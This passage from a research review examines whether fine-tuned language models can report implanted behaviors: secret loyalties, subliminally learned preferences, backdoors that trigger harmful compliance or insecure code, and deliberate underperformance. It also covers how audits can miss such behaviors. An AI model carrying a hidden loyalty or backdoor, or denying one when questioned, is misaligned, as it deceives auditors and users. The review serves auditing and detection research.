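Contrasting examples, which show the model behaving normally, could also suppress self-reports. Goel and colleagues trained their models to answer as the original model would when the code was missing or wrong. The original model has no information about the hidden topic, so this training favors an uninformed answer to any question without the code, including questions about training. Shenoy and colleagues also included ordinary answers in some of their datasets. The datasets for triggered behaviors had 1,000 ordinary answers alongside 1,500 to 2,000 examples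 of the behavior, and those for constant quirks had 500 ordinary answers. But their models for decision rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home, had no contrasting examples, and the overall average doesn't show whether those models self-reported better.

The conditional experiments are more relevant to secret loyalties, because a loyalty that appeared in every conversation would soon be discovered. Lamerton and Roger's models favored their politician only in narrow circumstances.

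Strict scoring probably doesn't explain the low rates, because Shenoy and colleagues used a lenient grader. A model that had learned to underperform deliberately on number theory could get credit for admitting to underperforming on math, and one that gave overly long answers only had to say "I have issues with response length." If a grader like this were applied to loyalties, it might accept "I favor one country" from the Norway model, which would raise the confession rate even though the answer doesn't name Norway.

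Some of the models may also have lacked the behavior they were asked about. Shenoy and colleagues found that their models showed the trained behaviors at very uneven rates on new prompts, and some didn't show them at all. An auditor should therefore measure the behavior before interpreting a denial. But most of the 14-billion-parameter models had evidently learned something they could describe, because a trained introspection adapter raised their rate of correct descriptions to 77%. In one model that had learned to add safety warnings to its sentences, words about hazards and protective gear were detectable in the middle layers but faded before the output.

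None of these studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the factors' relative importance is unknown. A simple first test would be to ask the risk-trained model an open question about its peculiarities, or to retrain the topic models without a code and ask them the same question again.

### Whether the answer is about the model

A correct self-description can also come from general knowledge about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on twelve models with no implanted behavior. They ran each model on nine evaluations, one of which measured how often it gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions, such as on different school subjects.

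The models' predictions about themselves barely correlated with their behavior, averaging 0.04. When the team asked the same question about AI agents in general, the correlation with the model's actual behavior was 0.16. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlations to 0.24 for questions about themselves and 0.28 for questions about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves correlated more strongly with the model's behavior, at 0.35.

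Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. A model that favors Norway may likewise deny it because hidden favoritism sounds improper.

These results don't contradict those of Bozoukov and colleagues, because predicting how often one will give in to pressure on each of many subjects is much harder than describing a single habit taught by recent training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may not represent a rate across many situations anywhere when it computes a single answer, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards it for keeping track of its own tendencies.

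The study does provide a useful control for fine-tuned models, which is to ask them the same question about others. Suppose the Norway model answers "Norway" when asked which country it favors, but gives that answer just as often when asked which country AI assistants in general favor. Training may then have changed its beliefs about all assistants, or just made "Norway" a likely answer to questions about countries. Naming lift wouldn't rule out either explanation, because a model trained to favor Portugal would show neither effect for Norway.

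### Naming a favorite after training on numbers

Some models name a favorite after fine-tuning on data that has no visible connection to it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a "teacher" model passes on a trait to a "student" model through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The teacher receives a system prompt telling it to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Although the student never sees the prompt, it may answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

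van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love him. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, named him in about 0.06%. The students also became more willing to answer at all: Qwen had refused 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians, and refused fewer after the training.

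For one animal, the panda, the team also tried to tell the two teachers' numbers apart with a simple statistical classifier. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The effect is unreliable. Ministral, a model of similar size, showed almost no effect. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

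Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the adapter's rank and on the system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt, students of a teacher that favored wolves named the wolf in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter. They also trained a student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 98% of answers when tested with that prompt and in 1% with Qwen's default prompt, so an auditor using only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

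Even the 78% result for Trump shows only that the student expresses a preference. The usual test questions ask for a favorite. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, used "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" The answer to such a question is another instance of the preference, as it was when the GPT-4.1 model called Reagan its favorite.

Self-report would be especially hard here, because the student model would have to connect its preference to training data that contained only numbers. If it answered "number sequences" to "What topic were you trained on?", the answer would describe the data correctly but leave out the preference. A proper test would measure naming lift on questions about training, using students of a teacher that favors owls and students of one that favors eagles.

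It is possible to get the animal's name in words without relying on the student's preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that the teacher's numbers came from a particular system prompt, s*. For any other prompt s, the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the numbers, is

L(s) = constant + average of KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) )

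where x is a request for numbers, y is the reply, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match, so the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest possible loss. In principle, a search for the prompt that best predicts the numbers should lead back to "You love cats".

Searching through all possible texts is impractical, so Hu and colleagues first optimized a block of numerical vectors in place of the system prompt. They then asked the same model to write out its system prompt in words, and kept the sentences that predicted the data best. On data from four animal-loving teachers, the resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When a separate language model instead proposed prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts, its prompts never named the animal. Hu and colleagues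 note that this fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that models can't identify the animal by inspecting the numbers.

The method is closer to a report than a stated favorite is, but the model's answer describes an instruction in its current input, not a disposition that fine-tuning stored in its weights. The method also recovered the animal from datasets that barely changed the student's preference, including those for two Llama models. An auditor reading the students' ordinary answers would have had no reason to suspect that the numbers came from a biased teacher.

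## How a change in the weights becomes a spoken name

Fine-tuning changes the numbers in a model's weight matrices, none of which is itself a statement about Norway. The best-studied explanation for how the model can still make such a statement is that a small adapter often does little more than add one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that this addition produces both the behavior and the model's description of it.

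### What the adapter adds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer of the model updates that list. Suppose that a weight matrix W in one layer receives the list x. With a LoRA adapter attached, the output is

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. Multiplying this out gives Wx, which is what the original model would have produced, plus (α/r)BAx. The second term is everything the adapter contributes. It is itself a vector, and because x differs from token to token, it can differ too.

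In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using the risky-choice task and the Locations and Functions tasks. An adapter on one well-chosen layer did as well on the risk task as adapters on every layer. On the other two tasks it did better, because models with adapters on every layer could infer almost nothing about the hidden city or function.

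The team then compared the vectors that the single-layer adapters added to 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. They measured the cosine similarity between all 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ignoring sign, nearly every pair scored close to 1. These adapters used essentially one direction for both naval history and lotteries, although a rank-64 adapter can use 64 independent directions. The added vectors can still vary in length, so an adapter may have a stronger effect on some tokens than on others.

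### One vector in place of the adapter

If the adapter always pushes in the same direction, a fixed vector in that direction should be able to replace it. Wang and colleagues extracted such a vector both by averaging the adapter's vectors and by computing their first principal component, the single direction that best accounts for them. They scaled it to the average size of the adapter's push. When the function was 3x + 2, a model with the extracted vector instead of the adapter could also identify the function, though less well and less consistently.

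They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. On the risk, city and function tasks, these did as well as the adapters or better. (A fixed vector could even produce a behavior that depended on a trigger.)

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated both tests on the models that learned to write insecure code or to play the word game. The table shows the share of answers the researchers classified as self-aware.

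| Trained behavior | Rank-1 adapter | Extracted vector | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only push in one direction, because its B matrix has a single column. These figures show that the size of the push doesn't need to depend on the input either. The word game is the most relevant case for naming, because a constant vector made a model hint at one particular word about as often as the adapter did.

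### A concept the model already had

Wang and colleagues explain this with what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". Before fine-tuning, the model has an internal representation of a concept such as risk, and many of its computations use it. Fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the activations toward that representation. The model then chooses the riskier lottery and also answers "risk" when asked what it prefers, because both computations use the representation.

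A loyalty could work the same way. Pretraining gives the model a representation of Norway connected to gas exports, whaling, fjords and the word "Norway". Fine-tuning on slanted advice might just strengthen that representation, which would explain how a model can produce a name that never appeared in its fine-tuning data.

Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from the logit lens. A model's last step turns activations into logits, which are scores for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step directly to a vector from the middle of the model. For the model trained to choose safe options, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet", although the training data never labeled any option as safe or risky.

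The evidence is weaker for names. When the team applied the logit lens to the vector for the hidden city of Tokyo, the top tokens were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", none related to Japan. The trained vectors also looked very different from the obvious candidate, the average difference between the model's activations on a city's real name and on its codename. Adding that difference in an early layer worked too, so more than one vector seems to be effective. An auditor who extracts the vector from a model that favors Norway therefore shouldn't expect to read "Norway" off it, even if the model can say the name.

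### Leakage

If fine-tuning only adds a constant vector, the model may answer correctly without any self-knowledge. A vector that moves the model toward the concept of Norway will make the word "Norway" more likely in any answer where a country would fit. This effect, called leakage, is the main alternative to the idea that the model is reporting something about itself.

Suppose ten countries are equally likely answers to a question, each with a probability of 10%, and fine-tuning raises the logit of "Norway" by 2. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logit, and e² is about 7.4, so Norway's probability becomes 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or about 45%. The increase is the same whether the question is "Which country do you favor?" or "Which country does the man at the bus stop favor?"

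Naming lift doesn't detect the problem. A model pushed equally hard toward Portugal would name Norway in about 6% of answers, so the Norway model would have a naming lift of 39 points even with no self-knowledge.

The same arithmetic may account for part of the gap between the high and low self-report rates in the previous section. For a word whose probability was p, a push of δ gives

p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

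With δ = 2, an answer to a two-way question rises from 50% to 88%. An answer that started at 1% rises only to 7%, and one that started at 0.1% rises to 0.7%. A model could look fully self-aware on "risk or safety?" and ignorant on "Do you have any peculiarities?" with exactly the same push. (The example is a simplification, since a vector added in a middle layer passes through later layers that may amplify or cancel it depending on the question.)

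### Controls for leakage

The most direct control is to ask the same question about someone else, as Blandfort and Pawar did with AI agents in general. All the sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues published are about the model itself or the word it tries to get the user to say, so the answers can't distinguish self-knowledge from leakage. Asking about a stranger tests for leakage better than asking about another AI system, because the training has no bearing on which country a stranger favors.

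The results should be compared in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a push of 2 adds 2 to the log-odds of a name however likely the name was initially. In percentage points, the same push would look larger on some questions than on others. In a hypothetical case, the untrained model answers "Norway" 10% of the time to each question, and the fine-tuned model answers "Norway" 70% of the time when asked about itself and 45% when asked about the stranger. The log-odds rise by about 3 on the question about itself and by about 2 on the question about the stranger. Leakage could explain the rise of 2 common to both questions, which leaves a rise of about 1 specific to the model.

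Even that difference has another possible cause. The model learned its slant while answering users in its own voice, so the slant may be stronger whenever a question contains "you". Asking "Which country do you think this man favors?" would help test this, because the question contains "you" but is about someone else's preference.

An auditor could also create leakage deliberately by taking a copy of the model that was not fine-tuned and adding a plain "Norway" vector, computed from ordinary text about the country. The auditor would adjust the vector's strength until the copy names Norway for the stranger as often as the fine-tuned model does. If the fine-tuned model still names Norway more often than the copy when each is asked about itself, something other than leakage must explain the extra answers.

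Agarwal (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* and found severe spillover into the model's answers about other cooks. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes from which he had removed five ingredients, including garlic and butter. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the trained model left out all five for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. When asked what a professional chef would use in the traditional dish, it mentioned at least one of the five for only 36% of dishes, down from 93%.

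The training also made the model worse at naming what it avoided. When asked to list ingredients that a chef would use but it would not, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model, which had no such aversion. A version trained by rewarding the absence of the ingredients did worse on both counts, at 14% and 0.07. Agarwal then rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own cooking and including them in a chef's, but it ended up including them almost everywhere.

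In this case leakage works against naming, because a model that has learned not to write "garlic" has trouble writing "I avoid garlic". The effect on an audit depends on whether the training promotes or suppresses the name. Leakage helps a model trained to recommend Norway name it when asked, but it may make a model trained to leave Denmark out of its recommendations less likely to write "Denmark", even in a confession.

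### Traces in unrelated text

Leakage requires the push to be present even on topics unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it usually is in the models researchers build for experiments. They studied 33 of these "model organisms", with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

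They then inserted these differences into a prompt and recorded which words the model produced. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations as a steering vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included an offer of "a cozy cat coffee".

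The team tested how informative the traces were by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it what each model had been trained on. With the traces and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the traces, an agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. So a name can be present in a model's activations on almost any text even if the model doesn't say it when questioned.

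Minder and colleagues think the push is a form of overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always favoring that subject. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction with the original model's, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, but in two of the three models they tested, predictions of ordinary text got better.

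Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant identifying only the general subject. But the mixing also made some models learn the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

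Leakage is therefore probably strongest in the models that supply most of the evidence on self-report. If a company slipped a preference for Norway into a broad training run, the resulting push might be much weaker, and its model might name Norway less often than a research model with the same preference. The contrasting examples that Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues used may also have weakened the push. A constant push toward basketball makes a model worse at imitating ordinary answers, so training on those answers should reduce it.

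### Reports that need more than one push

Some self-reports are too detailed for a single push to explain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 invented agents, with 50 choices per agent. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Each agent weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100 that never appeared in the data.

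The team used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

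A vector that makes "ceiling height" more likely in every answer can't produce 500 different numbers, some of them negative. But the prompts told the model to imagine being Macbeth, so the weights were Macbeth's rather than its own. The name also gave the model a label to attach the evidence to, as "City 50337" did in the Locations task. The result is better evidence that models can state an inferred rule than that they know which rules are their own.

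### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A different approach is to create an internal state deliberately and test whether the model can detect it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives an example of the leakage problem. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because that word has become likely. To avoid this, Lindsey asked a question that the injected word can't answer.

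For each of 50 random words, he recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the word. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked on each trial whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the word's vector to the activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

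Lindsey also checked whether the vectors just make the model say yes. They did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answered no. The model might also have claimed a detection just to bring up the word, so he told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported injections in 18% of trials.

The results were much weaker when the model had no warning. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the injection. An auditor who asks an open question similarly gives the model no warning.

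### Detecting an injection and naming it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al.) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept vector. The model has internal features that promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many weak signals in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the "No" features. Restoring the most important "No" features to their normal level reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

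The concept injection researchers consider naming an injected concept less interesting than detecting it, since it is unsurprising that a model can say "bread" after someone adds a "bread" vector to a late layer. This seriously limits what their experiments show about whether a model can name an entity it favors. The experiments show that a model can sometimes tell that *something* is affecting it, which leakage doesn't explain. But the name could still come from leakage, with the vector directly making the word more likely.

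Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-weight models and found that the models could detect an injection without reliably identifying it. When they couldn't identify it, the models tended to make up common, concrete concepts.

Whether a model could detect injections depended on its earlier training. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials without one, roughly as often as in trials with one. In a family of models with public checkpoints, accurate detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce it, and most of the model organisms in this report learned their behaviors that way.

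Chat training also seems to suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. So some denials may come from a learned habit of disclaiming inner states.

### Objections to the injection experiments

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. In the original design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where experimenters have altered its activations, so the two explanations predict the same answers. Singh et al. added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept.

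Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often classified these prompts as injections. The team then added a third answer option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. This confusion weakens the claim that the model is inspecting its own activations. It may not matter to an auditor, who can use a report like "something is pushing me toward Norway" whatever the model believes about the cause.

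Singh and colleagues also think a better score wouldn't be conclusive. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect injections accurately without representing anything about itself. They would want evidence of a second internal process that represents the first. The circuit in Gemma is a start, but it could still just be detecting irregularities.

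Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a model may need only a simple computation to identify a change in its own activations. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, a model with public training checkpoints, which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find the sentence from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

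The probe did better than chance even on untrained networks with random weights, with 37.2% correct. An injection is evidently easy to detect, so detecting one is weak evidence that a model can report less conspicuous facts about itself. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so one poor result doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

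An adapter's effect on the activations might be harder for a model to detect than an injected vector. The injected vector appears suddenly in a model that has never run with it, whereas the adapter has been active on every token throughout fine-tuning, so the model may have no normal state to compare it with.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of the reply they would give to a prompt. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two models' predictions on new kinds of prompts.

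Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behavior (49.4% compared with 36.6%). After the team changed GPT-4o's behavior with further fine-tuning, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, even though they hadn't trained it on any predictions about the new behavior.

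The team suggests that the mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model computes internally what it would answer and then reports the feature it was asked about. The failures fit this explanation. The models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's doubts (74.5% against 76.5%).

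Self-simulation could help reveal a loyalty if the auditor asks about the right situation. The Norway model might correctly predict that it would recommend the Norwegian bid, but the auditor could learn the same thing by giving it the bids and seeing which one it recommends. To name Norway in reply to a general question, the model would have to simulate many such decisions and find what they have in common.

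*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that two models with different training data or learning tendencies may differ in how well they predict each model's outputs even if neither introspects. Training both on the same facts doesn't remove those differences.

More recent results conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer, and reported that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no privileged access. They gave models records of their own past behavior and asked them to predict the rest. An outside model with the same records predicted better, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19 for the models predicting themselves. The two studies used different tasks, and the advantage in *Looking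 Inward* was confined to short, simple answers. Models may have privileged access to a single short reply but not to a broad tendency such as a loyalty.

A correct name might not count as introspection even if it came from the model's own weights. Binder and colleagues count a report as introspective only if a stronger model with access to the first model's training data would not give the same answer. A stronger model that read thousands of conversations slanted toward Norway could probably name Norway too. The first model's answer would meet the definition if the data fit Norway and Sweden equally well, but the model came to favor only Norway and named it.

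## Whether a model can state the condition that triggers its behavior

Many trained behaviors depend on a condition. Suppose a model recommends Norwegian suppliers only when the user mentions a deadline, and otherwise gives balanced advice. An auditor can ask it three separate questions.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does your behavior depend on a hidden condition? | "Yes" |
| What sets it off? | "A mention of a deadline" |
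| What do you do then? | "I recommend Norwegian suppliers" |

A model that answers one of these three questions correctly may fail the others. The question about what the model does matters most to an auditor who wants the name of the favored entity, because its answer contains "Norway". The trigger matters more to someone who wants to reproduce the behavior or filter out the inputs that cause it, and it seems to be the hardest of the three for a model to report.

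### Acting on a condition without reporting it

A model can learn a condition almost perfectly and still fail to say that it has one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* trained Gemma 3 12B on a task called Risk Backdoor, in which the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. The model chose correctly on almost all triggered examples held out from training. But when tested on whether it would report having a backdoor, it did worse than the original model, which had none.

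The model was accurate on new examples, so it had learned the condition and not just memorized its training set, but it couldn't describe the condition. The training examples without the trigger may have kept the model from reporting it, as contrasting examples may have done for Goel and colleagues' models. A different setup might also do better, since the scores were, according to the paper, poor compared with those Betley and colleagues had reported for the task.

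Agarwal's recipe model had a similar gap with no trigger involved. It rarely listed the ingredients it had learned to avoid. But when he asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, its answers predicted what it left out of its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Adding 20 training examples that listed all five banned ingredients did not make the model better at listing them. Because the model answered questions about particular cases better than it stated the rule behind them, an auditor might learn more by asking the Norway model what it would recommend for an urgent order and for a routine one than by asking what its advice depends on.

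### How a constant push can produce a conditional behavior

The Risk Backdoor behavior also appeared when the team replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, which they always added at the last token before the answer. Small adapters often add a constant vector too, but this seems incompatible with a backdoor, which has to change the output in one case and leave it alone in another.

The likely explanation is attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The last token produces a query q, and each token j in the text produces a key k_j and a value v_j. The last token then receives a weighted sum of the values, with weights

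a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the query. Adding a fixed vector to the last token shifts its query, and the shift raises the weight of any token whose key points in a similar direction. If the trigger is such a token, the model attends to it. If the trigger's value also happens to point toward risk, the model picks the risky option. Without the trigger, the shifted query has no matching key.

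In a hypothetical example, a text has 100 tokens with equal scores, so each gets 1% of the attention. If the vector raises the trigger's score by 5, the trigger's share rises to about 60% (e⁵ ≈ 148, and 148 / (148 + 99) ≈ 0.60). In a text without the trigger, every token stays at about 1%.

The team checked this by restoring the original model's queries at the last token. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

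If the explanation is right, the model stores the condition as a pattern to match rather than as a statement about the trigger. When an auditor's question leaves out the trigger, nothing matches the pattern, so the model may have no way to use what it learned. Information about the trigger can still be found by examining the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weight changes alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

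### The reversal curse

A model trained on demonstrations always sees the trigger before the behavior. For example, the user mentions a deadline, and then the reply favors a Norwegian supplier. A question about the trigger requires the model to work backward from the behavior to its cause. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that models trained on "A is B" usually could not answer questions that required the reverse, "B is A".

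The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as who composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in many paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
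| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the model had learned the name before the description and the question gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Naming lift can detect a small increase that plain answers hide, but here there was no increase for an auditor to detect. A larger dataset and other model sizes gave the same result. The problem is specific to facts learned in training, since a model like GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact in its prompt.

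The effect also appeared with real facts, but it was weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The team suspects this is because the training data mentions the parent first less often.

Another experiment in the paper tested something closer to a trigger. The team trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. When asked the question, the models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, if it had put the answer first, as in "Answer with X when you see Y". Word order may therefore matter in document-trained models too. A document stating that the model "recommends Norwegian suppliers when users mention a deadline" puts the behavior first, so it should help the model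 name its trigger more than it helps the model respond to that trigger.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the curse using a one-layer model that stores the links between entities in a single matrix. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the entry that leads from Alice to Bob but not the one that leads from Bob to Alice, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives every possible wife the same score.

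Adding uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" changes this. The matrix must then also link each person to themselves, and the simplest matrix that does both also links Bob to Alice. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, these sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to up to 50%. However, the proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. Conversations that contain a trigger never mention the relation between the trigger and the behavior, so it is unclear whether the method would work for them.

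In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose that the reversal curse occurs because a model represents an entity once in its lower layers when it reads the name and again in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and training fails to link the two representations. To test whether transformers can learn reversal at all, they replaced names made of several tokens with a single symbol for each entity. Ordinary transformers then reversed facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the correct answer always comes first) between 0.81 and 0.975. If Wang and Sun are right, training a model to react when it reads "Norway" may do little to make it write "Norway".

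### Reports of the behavior without the trigger

The reversal curse suggests that models should describe a conditional behavior more easily than its trigger. Researchers train reporting adapters to make models describe what they have learned, and results from these adapters fit this prediction.

Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. They applied an adapter to each model and had another model condense the answers into five guesses about the hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. Individual answers described the behavior 7% to 28% of the time, but they didn't mention the cipher.

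Shenoy and colleagues find the omission unsurprising, because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. But the models did learn to write their replies in the ciphers they could not name. The adapter may also have caused the omission, since its own training examples included no ciphers.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found the same limit in their own adapter. One of their models answered in French whenever a rare token appeared in the prompt. They trained an adapter for each of five checkpoints saved during that model's fine-tuning. At the two checkpoints where the behavior was absent or weak, the adapters reported it correctly in five tries on at most 8% of questions. At the three where it was strong, they did so on more than 50%. The reports evidently depended on what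 the model had learned to do, not just on the data it had seen.

The adapters from Kutsyk and Zieliński and from Shenoy and colleagues often described a behavior correctly but gave a made-up trigger for it, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behavior, so they give no rate for correct triggers.

Some invented triggers come from the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had used in an exercise on detecting deliberate underperformance. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong "unless a password is included". The topics and passwords resembled the adapter's training examples, not the behavior of the two models. An auditor who took the answer literally would waste time looking for a password.

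### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to teach models to name their triggers. They studied five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and another made a model write insecure code. The team gave each model a request without the trigger, told it what kind of misbehavior a trigger would cause, and asked it to reason in writing and propose one. If s is the true trigger and s′ is the guess, the score is

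|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

The score is what a guess and the correct answer have in common divided by everything that appears in either, so an exact match scores 1 and a guess with no overlap scores 0. The team counted only the best of several guesses.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models in the first test scored 0, even with 200 guesses. The team then added reversed examples, which train a model to produce the request that led to a given reply. The scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. The paper cites earlier reports that this method worked on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. It suggests that smaller models may not reason well enough to benefit, and that the earlier backdoors were simpler.

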